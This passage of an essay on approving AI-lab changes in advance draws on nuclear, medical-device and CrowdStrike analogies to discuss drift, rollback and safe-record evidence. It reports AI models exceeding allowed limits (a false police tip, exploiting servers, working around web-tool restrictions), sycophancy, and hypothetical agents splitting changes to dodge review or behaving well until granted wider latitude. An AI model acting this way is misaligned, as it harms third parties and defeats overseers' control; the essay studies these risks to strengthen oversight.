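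A reactor operator would probably need years to make 22 changes of the maximum allowed size. The laboratory in the earlier example allows 150 changes a week within its envelope. If 22 of one week's changes each used a tenth of the remaining margin on the same safety measure, 90% of that margin would be gone within the week.

### A baseline that moves

The nuclear rule deliberately moves the baseline. Its paragraph (c)(3) requires engineers to compare a proposal with the plant as it now stands, because the NRC wanted these decisions to rest on complete and accurate information. If last month's change used up a cooling system's spare capacity, an engineer working from last year's report could assign the same capacity to another pump.

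Two commenters worried that companies would have to search all their past evaluations for the most cautious result and use it as the baseline. The NRC replied that the rule required no such search. This reasonably limited the work for a plant with decades of records, but it also gave up a possible defense against drift. An AI laboratory that keeps its old models and runs its tests automatically could make the same comparison with much less work.

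Medical devices show the risk of approving products through a long chain of comparisons. US manufacturers can bring many devices to market, usually without a clinical trial, by showing the FDA that they are substantially equivalent to a device already sold. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced DePuy's ASR XL hip implant back through dozens of earlier devices over more than five decades. Some of those devices had already gone out of use because too many failed. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010 after an unusually large share of patients needed a second operation.

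The chain shows that resemblance to an approved device is weak evidence of safety when that device was itself approved because it resembled another. Drift may not have caused the failures, since a single comparison might have missed the same design fault. The FDA cleared such devices one at a time, so case-by-case approval does not protect against drift if each reviewer looks only at the latest step.

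### Offsetting and splitting

Anyone who wants to limit the total effect of small changes must decide whether improvements can offset losses. Because the NRC is concerned about such offsetting, engineers must review unrelated changes separately. Some companies had wanted to treat all their planned changes as a single project to restore, maintain or improve the plant. The Institute's draft lets engineers evaluate changes together if one makes another necessary or if they jointly address a design or operational issue.

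Evaluating changes separately prevents offsetting, but it also allows a large increase to avoid approval if it is split into smaller changes. At the plant in the example, a single change that adds 50 rem needs approval because it exceeds the allowance of 27.5, but two unrelated changes of 25 rem each do not. The first takes the dose from 25 to 50, and the second, which may add up to 10% of the remaining 250 rem, takes it to 75. Under a total budget of 27.5 rem, the increase would need approval either way. Splitting is a greater concern when the proposer is an AI agent, because an agent can divide a change into ten parts with almost no extra effort.

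Tracking the total requires numbers, because 20 findings of "no more than minimal" can't be added up. One objection to the reporting requirement that the NRC dropped in 1999 was that companies would have to put figures on increases that their engineers had judged only in words.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let companies use quantitative risk results. This could make the total effect of many changes easier to calculate, because companies could express each change's effect in the same unit, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. But the proposal would also relax the control on evaluation methods for companies with an approved program for checking their models. If a company changes its method between two calculations, the difference between the results reflects both the change in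 the plant and the change in method. To measure drift, the company would have to recalculate the plant's earlier risk with the new method.

### Bio-creep

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the decline in effectiveness that can occur when they test each new drug against the previous one and accept it if it is not much worse. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tested whether the same decline would occur in medical software that its manufacturer keeps updating under a pre-approved plan.

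In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a manufacturer regularly proposes a new version of a program that detects a disease. An automatic policy uses newly collected patient data to compare it with earlier versions on two measures: sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. A new version is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. The researchers ran each simulation 50 times with different approval policies.

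In the slow-decline simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The manufacturer alternated which measure got worse, so every pair of updates left both 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, every proposal was designed to be a large improvement on the current version. The table gives specificity, and the results for sensitivity were almost the same.

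| Approval policy | Slow decline, final | Ups and downs, final | Large improvements, average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | Uninformative | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error allowance | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
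| The same, with a larger allowance after proven improvements | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

When the policy compared each update with the latest version, the program lost nearly seven points in the slow decline, although the policy approved only about nine updates in 200 rounds. Comparing updates with the first version prevented most of that loss. In the second simulation, however, this policy approved later updates that undid the program's improvement, because they only had to match the poor original.

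Both policies with an error allowance avoided these failures. They require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved before it, and they limit the number of bad approvals expected from chance. Each new comparison uses part of the allowance, which the policy recovers once the comparison leaves a moving window of 15 rounds. If little of the allowance is left, a new version needs stronger evidence. The second policy also restores some of the allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, so a manufacturer with a record of real improvements can move faster.

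The policy with the basic allowance delayed improvements, so patients treated in the meantime would have had a worse program. In the third simulation, it adopted about three updates, compared with 18 under blanket approval. The final versions were almost equally good, but average specificity over the period was 3.7 points lower with the basic allowance. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained one model on a growing set of data. Average sensitivity was 82.5% under the same policy and 92.2% under blanket approval, though the final versions again differed by less than a point.

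These results depend on patients and data sources staying much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions that changed so much that a bad update could look good for a while. In that simulation, the policy with the basic allowance ended with a specificity of 63.2%, 14 percentage points below a program that was never updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), designs policies for shifting conditions. An AI laboratory would face the same difficulty when its models move to new users and tasks.

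Feng and colleagues conclude that, even under stable conditions, no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts conduct a comprehensive review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

### Changes that looked good separately

The sycophantic GPT-4o update, discussed earlier as an example of what human testers can notice, is probably also a case of changes interacting. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version released on April 25, 2025 flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

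OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, in a post that Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called relatively thin. A few days later, OpenAI explained more fully that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new uses of feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment, so the interaction is plausible but not established as the cause.

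The draft envelope described earlier would have sent the new reward to a person for review, because the reward changes how training grades the model. It might have let the fresher data through without review. But a reviewer who examined only the reward could easily have approved it, since it had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it on its own. The reviewer would have needed to see the combined model and the results of a sycophancy test.

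A laboratory can look for interactions between changes by testing the finished combination before anyone uses it. It cannot test every possible combination, because 150 changes form 11,175 pairs alone. Testing the finished combination is especially important when agents work in parallel. Two agents might each test a change against Monday's model and get a good result, but when the laboratory combines the changes on Wednesday, neither agent has tested the resulting model.

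### Repeated training and self-modification

A test can miss small losses that add up. The automated alignment researchers described at the beginning had a check on general ability that could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Suppose a laboratory trains five faults out of a model in turn, and each fix lowers general ability by five points. If the laboratory compared each version only with the previous one, every fix would probably pass, and the model would end up 25 points worse. Comparing each version with the original would probably catch the loss after the third fix, when it reached 15 points.

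Drift can also happen without a training run for a person to approve. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents that learn from experience, including those that run on leading models, can become less safe as they accumulate memories. An agent that saves a note after every task makes many small changes to its later behavior, and a laboratory may not count any of them as a change. To control this drift, the laboratory would have to treat the agent's stored memory as part of the baseline and test the agent with that memory in place.

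### Frozen reference models

A frozen reference is an old version that the laboratory keeps unchanged for comparison. Its main advantage is that accumulated changes are easier to detect than single ones. In the earlier example, a model complied with 1% of harmful requests against a limit of 3%, and a test with 1,000 requests per model was too small to detect one maximal change of 0.2 percentage points. Ten maximal changes would raise the rate to 2.3%. That is 1.3 points above the frozen reference, more than twice the test's standard error, so the same test would probably detect it.

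The FDA's two comparisons, with the original device and with the most recent version, detect a decline below the original. But a device that has improved a great deal could lose that improvement in small steps without failing either comparison. The laboratory should therefore also keep the best approved version for each safety measure as a reference. If an old model can't use new tools or attempt new tasks, the laboratory needs a newer reference for those abilities.

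Ferrario and Hatherley point out that users' understanding of a system can stay tied to an earlier version, which gives users a baseline of their own. If a company notifies users only when a single update passes a threshold, ten smaller updates could transform the system without any notice. The company can avoid this by measuring the change from the last version it told users about.

### Cumulative budgets

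A cumulative budget limits the total loss a series of changes may cause before a person has to decide. In the example of harmful requests, the laboratory might allow an increase of 0.5 percentage points from the original 1%, however many changes produce it. It would need a separate budget for each important measure. Otherwise, a gain in politeness could offset a loss in security.

The laboratory should measure the total effect directly by comparing the current model with the frozen reference. Adding up the measured effects of individual changes is less accurate because their errors accumulate. Suppose each of 25 comparisons uses fresh samples, so that the errors are independent, and has a standard error of 0.5 points. Their sum then has a standard error of 2.5 points, five times the budget.

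A direct comparison counts improvements as well as losses, so a proposer could offset a new weakness by fixing an old one. That may be acceptable if both affect the same measure in the same way. It is a bad trade if the model refuses more requests for dangerous chemistry but helps with more cyberattacks, leaving the overall refusal rate unchanged. Measuring each category separately reveals such trades, but each category then needs its own sample.

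Agents that share a budget also compete for it. If the first to submit changes use it all up, a more valuable change submitted later has to wait for a person to review it. The laboratory could reserve part of the budget for urgent repairs or divide it among projects. An agent might still avoid the limit by moving losses to something nobody measures.

### Full reviews and expiry

A periodic full review is the best of these remedies for finding interactions between changes and unmeasured losses, because people can look for problems that no budget covers. The interval between reviews has to match the pace of change. At 150 changes a week, a laboratory with quarterly reviews would make about 1,950 changes between them. Reviewers could not read them all, so they would have to examine the resulting models and the current state of the safeguards, then search the records if they found something wrong.

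If an authorization expires after a set number of changes, the timing of its review depends on activity instead of the calendar. The limit also caps the total margin the changes can use. If each change can use at most a tenth of the remaining margin, three changes can use at most about 27% of the original margin. Three is far too few for most purposes, and 150 trivial experiments should not count as much as 150 updates to a public product. The laboratory could count only changes that reach a model in regular use. GPT-4o had received five major updates in ChatGPT by May 2025, according to Willison (2025), so a limit of three or four would have required at least one full review in its first year.

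A count of changes has the same weakness as a queue, because proposers can combine many changes into one to avoid using it up. A cumulative budget removes most of that advantage, since a combined change uses as much of the budget as its parts would separately. The laboratory can therefore use the budget to limit measured losses and the count to make sure people look for unmeasured ones.

Renewing a standing authorization can restart the drift. Suppose reviewers find that a model has lost a fifth of its margin, decide this is acceptable, and make the model's current state the new reference. Changes made under the next authorization can then use up a fifth of what remains. After five such renewals, 67% of the original margin would be gone. Reviewers can prevent this by keeping the original reference through each renewal and replacing it only by a separate decision, after reviewing the total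 loss since the beginning.

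## Reversibility as a condition for approval in advance

A laboratory that keeps its old models to measure drift can also go back to one of them. This suggests a simple argument for approving changes in advance. If the laboratory can easily undo a change, wrongly allowing it does little harm, so reviewing it beforehand matters less.

The earlier rule for doubtful changes calls for review when the chance that a change belongs outside the envelope exceeds 0.6%, assuming that a missed change causes a loss equivalent to 100 hours. If rolling back to an earlier version cut that loss to six hours, the threshold would rise to 10%. Only 5% of all proposals belong outside the envelope, so the laboratory could skip review even for a change it knew nothing about.

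That conclusion is too strong for most changes, because a rollback doesn't reverse every effect and does nothing until somebody orders it.

### What a rollback restores

A laboratory can usually restore old weights easily, by sending requests to the earlier checkpoint. The model then behaves as it did before, provided the laboratory also restores the instructions, tools and stored memory that went with that checkpoint. But some effects of a change remain after the old weights are restored.

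If a change to access permissions exposes a model's weights for an hour, somebody may copy them. The laboratory can correct the permissions in a minute, but it cannot retrieve the copy.

Actions in the outside world can also be permanent. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes security tests that were left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In one case, a model published a software package that stayed online for only about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

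A third problem arises when a laboratory uses one model to write or grade training data for the next. Restoring the first model does not fix its successor, so the laboratory has to find every model trained on the bad data and retrain or discard it. Changes to a single model also build on one another. At 150 changes a week, a laboratory that discovers a fault after three weeks has made about 450 later changes, many of which it may have tested against the faulty version.

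A rollback can also break products that customers have rebuilt around the new version's answers. It doesn't help people who have already acted on the new version's bad advice, and it can bring back a security flaw that the new version had fixed.

### The value of keeping an option open

Economists worked out in the 1970s why an irreversible decision needs a stronger case than a reversible one. A planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk, because the average leaves out the chance to learn something and then decide differently. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for the development of a natural area that nobody could later restore. Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

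A hypothetical laboratory can either publish a model's weights, which anyone can then copy, or offer the model only through its own servers, so that it can later withdraw the model. In this example, both options bring the same returns, to isolate the effect of reversibility. The model earns $4 million in the first six months. In the next six, it has an 80% chance of earning another $10 million and a 20% chance of being misused and causing $30 million of harm. At the end of the first six months, the laboratory learns which will happen, whether or not it has released the model.

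| Choice | First six months ($ million) | Next six months, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 4 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 6 |
| Wait, then publish only if the model is safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Offer the model on its own servers now, and withdraw it if it is harmful | 4 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 12 |

A laboratory that ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at $2 million instead of $8 million, and would publish at once. The $6 million difference is the value of keeping the option open, and it makes waiting better than publishing. The laboratory has no such reason to delay the release on its own servers, because that release also keeps the option open.

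The $12 million depends on the laboratory noticing the harm in time. If it would notice only half the time, the total falls to $9 million. If it would never notice, the total is $6 million, the same as for publishing the weights, because the ability to reverse a change has no value if nobody detects the harm.

### Detection, restoration and harm

A laboratory can turn this into a condition for its envelope:

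time to detect + time to restore < time to serious harm

Time to detect runs from when the change takes effect until somebody notices the fault. Time to restore includes deciding to roll back as well as the technical work.

The laboratory should use cautious estimates instead of averages. Suppose it usually detects a fault in two days but takes 30 days in one case out of ten. If a fault causes serious harm after 14 days, one fault in ten would go unnoticed for too long, even though the average detection time is only 4.8 days.

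Somebody must also be able and willing to order the rollback. That person needs the necessary permissions, an intact earlier version, and a deputy for nights and weekends. They are less certain to be willing, because they may have championed the change, and customers may like the new version. The laboratory can therefore decide beforehand which measurements require a rollback, so that nobody has to argue for one during an incident. It should also prevent its agents from deleting old checkpoints or altering the rollback system without a person's approval.

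### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

A failure at the security company CrowdStrike shows how a quick withdrawal can still come too late. Its Falcon sensor software runs on customers' computers and monitors them for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two classes of update. One class, new versions of the sensor, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

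The other class, "Rapid Response Content", told the sensor which suspicious behavior to look for. CrowdStrike used it to respond quickly to new threats, so it sent out these updates after an automatic check, without a staged release. A faulty update of this kind can crash a computer just as faulty code can, even though the company describes these updates as configuration data and not code.

CrowdStrike released two of these updates at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. The company relied on a stress test from March, the automatic check, and four earlier releases of the same type that had worked.

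CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch that had existed since February. The definition for this type of content listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests and earlier releases accepted any value in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the July updates required a particular value in that field. The automatic check passed the update because it was also designed for 21 inputs. Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read the missing input.

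CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. By then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Computers that came online later were safe. But the sensor loads early in startup, so many affected machines crashed again before they could receive the correction, and people had to repair them one by one. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the failure.

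The company detected the problem quickly, but an affected computer could crash within moments of receiving the file. The 78 minutes also understate the recovery time, since withdrawing the file did not by itself get customers' computers working again.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

CrowdStrike's customers could see at once that something was wrong. AI developers have taken much longer to notice some of their models' actions.

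Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes unintended actions Claude took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

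In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions."

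Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude submitted it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented the harm before Anthropic knew about the tip. If a detective had followed up the tip in July, restoring an older model in September would not have recovered the detective's time.

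Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that a review of old transcripts uncovered most of these cases. Rijo also notes that Anthropic doesn't give the number of incidents or transcripts reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out a typical detection time. The company has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

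Even a deliberate search can miss a serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems. A fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan had overlooked and that Anthropic identified in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as severe.

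These cases concern a model's actions in tests, so they give no direct estimate of how long a laboratory would take to notice a bad training change. Noticing one could well take longer, because it may leave no single event in a transcript.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

After the July failure, CrowdStrike added staged release for Rapid Response Content. An update now goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and if it works there, to successively larger groups, called rings. After each expansion, CrowdStrike collects data from the computers during a "bake-in time" and rolls the update back if it finds a problem. Customers can also choose when and where to install updates. If the July update had gone first to 1% of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 80,000 would have failed instead of eight million.

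An AI laboratory can introduce a new model gradually by sending it 1% of users' requests and the rest to the old model, then raising the share in steps. With automatic rollback, a program restores the old model whenever a measurement crosses a set limit, such as a doubling of complaints. The program can act within minutes at any hour, without anyone having to admit a mistake.

All this assumes that a failure soon shows up in something the laboratory measures. CrowdStrike looks for crashes, sudden increases in false detections and performance problems. A crash is immediate and unmistakable, but a harmful training change may produce no such signal. Some faults improve the measurements, as when trial users responded well to the GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew. A model that recognizes a trial period might also behave well until the trial ends.

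Rare faults are hard to detect in a small group. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000 and the model has a million conversations a day, a 1% release produces one case every ten days on average. The laboratory would need to run the release for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of even one case, and a one-week trial would have about a 50% chance of producing none.

Staging helps more when a fault is visible but slow to appear. If users report each case of the same fault two weeks after it happens, a full release would produce about 140 cases before the first report, compared with one or two in a 1% release. The laboratory gets this benefit only if it waits longer than two weeks before widening the release.

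Automatic rollback has to balance missed faults against false alarms. If any one of 20 independent measurements can trigger a rollback, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless releases would be rolled back. Staff who tire of this may loosen the limits that trigger a rollback. A laboratory can also restrict how far an automatic update may go, as the FDA suggests for medical devices, so that an unnoticed fault does less damage.

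Staging works better for releases than for training. A laboratory can release a new model to 1% of its users, but a new grader can affect the behavior of the whole model it trains. The nearest equivalent in training is to try the grader on a small model first, though a fault may appear only in a larger one.

### The time test and the six changes

The six proposals from the laboratory's 200 a week give different results on this test:

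| Change | How long a fault could go unnoticed | What a rollback leaves behind | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate in a small experiment | About an hour | Wasted compute | Yes |
| New data mix | Days, if tests catch it before release | Wasted compute | Yes, until people use the model |
| New grader | Weeks or months | Models already trained with it | No |
| Edited tests | Possibly for good | Every decision based on the tests | No |
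| Removed logging step | Until somebody needs the record | A permanent gap in the record | No |
| Larger pretraining run | Unknown | The cost of the run and any stolen copies | Nobody can tell beforehand |

The data mix meets the reversibility condition because the draft envelope keeps a new model out of use until it has passed its tests. At that stage, a rollback only means discarding a file. After release, whether the condition is met depends on what the model can do. A model that only drafts text for people to check leaves more time for a rollback before serious harm than one that can send payments.

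Removing the logging step is as easy to reverse as any of the six, since an engineer can turn logging back on in a minute. The main danger is that faults in other changes will take longer to detect. If the laboratory detects a typical fault in two days with the log and restores the old version in one more, it finishes well within the 14 days before serious harm. If detection takes 30 days without the log, every change that relied on the log for detection fails the test. Anthropic could find the false police tip after 72 days only because it had kept a record of what Claude did.

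For the pretraining run, the laboratory cannot estimate the time to serious harm because it doesn't know what the model will be able to do. It can delete the weights afterwards, but it can't recover the compute, and deletion doesn't help if someone has already stolen a copy or the model has acted outside the laboratory during training.

### Why an imperfect rollback is still worth having

Defenders of reversibility can reply that almost no safeguard could meet a requirement to undo all harm. When CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, this repaired no computers, but it protected every machine that came online after 05:27. Similarly, a laboratory that restores an old model after a month still prevents further harm from the new one. Case-by-case approval also lets mistakes through, so reviewers need a way to roll back changes as much as those who approve them in advance.

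The reply justifies requiring a rollback for every change where one is possible, but not dropping the other conditions. If a rollback only halves the loss from a missed change, the threshold for review rises from 0.6% to 1.2%, still far below the 5% of proposals that belong outside the pre-authorization.

People may also approve changes more freely because they expect to be able to undo them. A laboratory can guard against this by rehearsing. CrowdStrike's plans after the failure included testing rollback, and an AI laboratory could restore an old model every quarter and record how long it takes. It could also plant a harmless fault in a test release and measure how long people or programs take to notice it.

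With those measurements, the laboratory could add a sixth condition to its draft envelope. The measured time to detect and restore would have to be shorter than a cautious estimate of the time to serious harm, and a named person would need the authority to order the rollback. The new grader would still go to a reviewer under condition 3, no matter how quickly the laboratory could restore the old one.

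## Widening the approved class after a safe record

Suppose the laboratory has used its draft envelope for seven weeks. Agents have made about 1,000 changes without individual approval, and nobody has found a harmful one. The research managers now want to let all 200 weekly proposals go ahead, including the 50 that people still review. They argue that the approved changes have done no harm, so the class can safely be larger.

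The argument assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm, that the additional changes resemble the earlier ones, and that the AI system will behave the same way when it is allowed to do more. Even if all three assumptions hold, 1,000 changes without harm are weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

### What 1,000 clean changes show

Let *q* be the chance that a change does harm, and suppose it is the same for every change. The chance that *n* changes in a row are all clean is:

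(1 − *q*)ⁿ

For 1,000 changes, the probability of seeing no harmful change falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the laboratory would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful change. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 0.3% per change. For any clean record of *n* changes, the bound is approximately 3/*n*.

At 200 changes a week, or 10,400 a year, a rate of 0.3% means 31 harmful changes a year. The true number may be zero, but the record doesn't rule out 31. To show that the number is below one a year, the laboratory would need about 31,200 clean changes, which is three years' worth. Working faster doesn't shorten the wait, because a laboratory that makes twice as many changes needs half the harm rate to stay below one harmful change a year. If one change turns out to be harmful, the laboratory would need about 49,300 changes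 instead.

Whether 31 harmful changes are too many depends on how much damage each one does. Under the earlier rule for doubtful changes, review is worthwhile when the expected loss from skipping it exceeds the 36 minutes it takes. The clean record needed to justify skipping review grows in proportion to the loss:

| Loss from one harmful change | Harm rate above which review is worthwhile | Clean changes needed | Time at 150 a week |
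|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of work | 0.6% | 500 | 3 weeks |
| 1,000 hours | 0.06% | 5,000 | 8 months |
| 10,000 hours | 0.006% | 50,000 | 6 years |

The managers therefore have a fair case for widening the approved class where the possible harms are mild, but their record is almost no evidence about the risk of something as rare and serious as the theft of a model's weights.

### Evidence from before the record

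In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the same problem for software that must almost never fail. The usual target for catastrophic failures in an airliner's critical systems is less than one per billion flight hours (about 114,000 years). They showed that if an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for some period without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, the laboratory's next 1,000 changes have about a 50% chance of all being clean, and its next 10,000 about a 9% chance.

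An assessor who has good reason to trust the system beforehand can conclude more. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo combine a clean record with the prior probability that the software has no faults at all. Applied to the laboratory, let *p* be the prior probability that no change in the class can do harm. If some can, let *x* be the chance that *n* changes would all be clean anyway. After *n* clean changes, the chance that the next *n* are also clean is:

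[*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*²] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*]

Nobody knows *x*, but a cautious assessor can use the value that gives the lowest answer. That answer is 83% if *p* is 50%, and 97% if *p* is 90%. For a period ten times as long as the record, the figures fall to 60% and 93%.

These figures support widening an approved class in proportion to its safe record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose something similar for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, where a period of limited safe use justifies a somewhat longer or wider one.

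*p* is hard to justify. Developers would need to understand training much better than they do to be 90% confident that no permitted change can do harm, even if the laboratory's envelope excludes graders, tests and logs and nobody uses a model before it passes its tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and doubts that anyone can confidently bound that risk even over a few months.

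### Harm that nobody has found yet

A change counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed any harm. Suppose a certain kind of fault shows up only when a person examines the change, and people have examined a random 100 of the 1,000. For that fault, the record consists of 100 clean changes, so the upper bound on its rate is about 3% per change, or roughly 300 faults a year.

How long the changes have been in use also matters. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip described earlier. At 150 changes a week, the laboratory reaches its first 1,000 changes in 47 days, so a fault that takes 72 days to find would not yet have been found in any of them.

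Some safety records have looked clean until problems were found later. Anyone who counted Anthropic's security tests in July 2026 would have missed the January incident described earlier, which Anthropic identified only in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safety classifier and retroactively revised one of its risk ratings.

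People can also mistake a missing response for a favorable one. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company had counted a missing answer to a staff survey question as a "no", in a survey small enough for one answer to matter. A laboratory makes the same mistake on a larger scale if it counts every change without a complaint as safe.

The remedy is to count a change only after someone has looked for harm and the change has been in use for longer than a cautious estimate of how long a fault takes to detect. The managers would then have to wait several more months before they had 1,000 changes to cite.

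### Additional changes that differ from the earlier ones

Widening a class admits changes that it used to exclude, so the record contains no examples of them. Suppose the laboratory has allowed customer-service dialogues to make up as much as 35% of a data mix. A record of 1,000 clean runs below 35% is only indirect evidence about 40%, and the laboratory may have little experience close to the old limit. If only 30 of those runs used more than 30% dialogues, the upper bound on the rate of harm in that range is about 10%.

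The safe record is even weaker evidence about the 50 changes a week that people still review. Forty of them are probably harmless, but the other ten include new graders and edits to tests, and a thousand harmless data mixes are no evidence that a new grader is safe.

An NRC rule finalized on October 22, 2026 deals with this problem sensibly. It lets companies that want to build commercial reactors use test data from government demonstration reactors, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). A laboratory could likewise require anyone who proposes a wider class to list how the new changes differ from those in the record and supply separate evidence on each difference.

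A clean record from a period without attacks is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave under attack, and widening the approved class gives attackers more reason to try. Willison, commenting on the automatic approval of coding agents' actions, worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, than about accidental damage.

### A stronger proposer with more at stake

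An AI system that intends to misuse a wider approved class has a strong reason to behave well until it gets one. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 90% chance that its research agent is safe, a 5% chance that it is careless and causes harm in 1% of its changes, and a 5% chance that it is waiting for a wider class to misuse. After 1,000 harmless changes, the laboratory can practically rule out carelessness, since a careless agent would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of such a record. But the chance that the agent is waiting rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, because a waiting agent would produce the same record as a safe one.

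Even if a model wasn't deliberately waiting to cause harm, it may have a clean record only because it wasn't capable of much, and its successor may be more capable. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that this is a practical concern.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.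 Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing.

If the risk stayed low because of limited capability, Anthropic's record up to July is weak evidence about any substantially more capable model. Experience with earlier models is one of the four grounds the company's own report gives for thinking severe hidden misalignment very unlikely. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is when that experience would be least useful.

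The same pattern appears in METR's reviews of automated AI research. In May, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because later evidence showed that the model could not do such research in key fields. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

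SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. A laboratory that had widened its approved class in February because of the "very low" rating would have had reason to reconsider by August.

### The nuclear proposals of 2026

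Nuclear regulators relaxed 50.59 in 1999 and now propose to relax it again. NRC (2026) describes the July proposal as informed by decades of operating experience, which is partly a track-record argument.

One revision would add a new way to meet criteria (i) and (ii), which limit increases in how often accidents and equipment malfunctions occur. A company could show that an increase is minimal by calculating how its proposed change affects the yearly chance of core damage and of a large, early release of radioactive material. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the agency must have accepted the model in an earlier application. The company would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of backup protection. The other six criteria would still apply.

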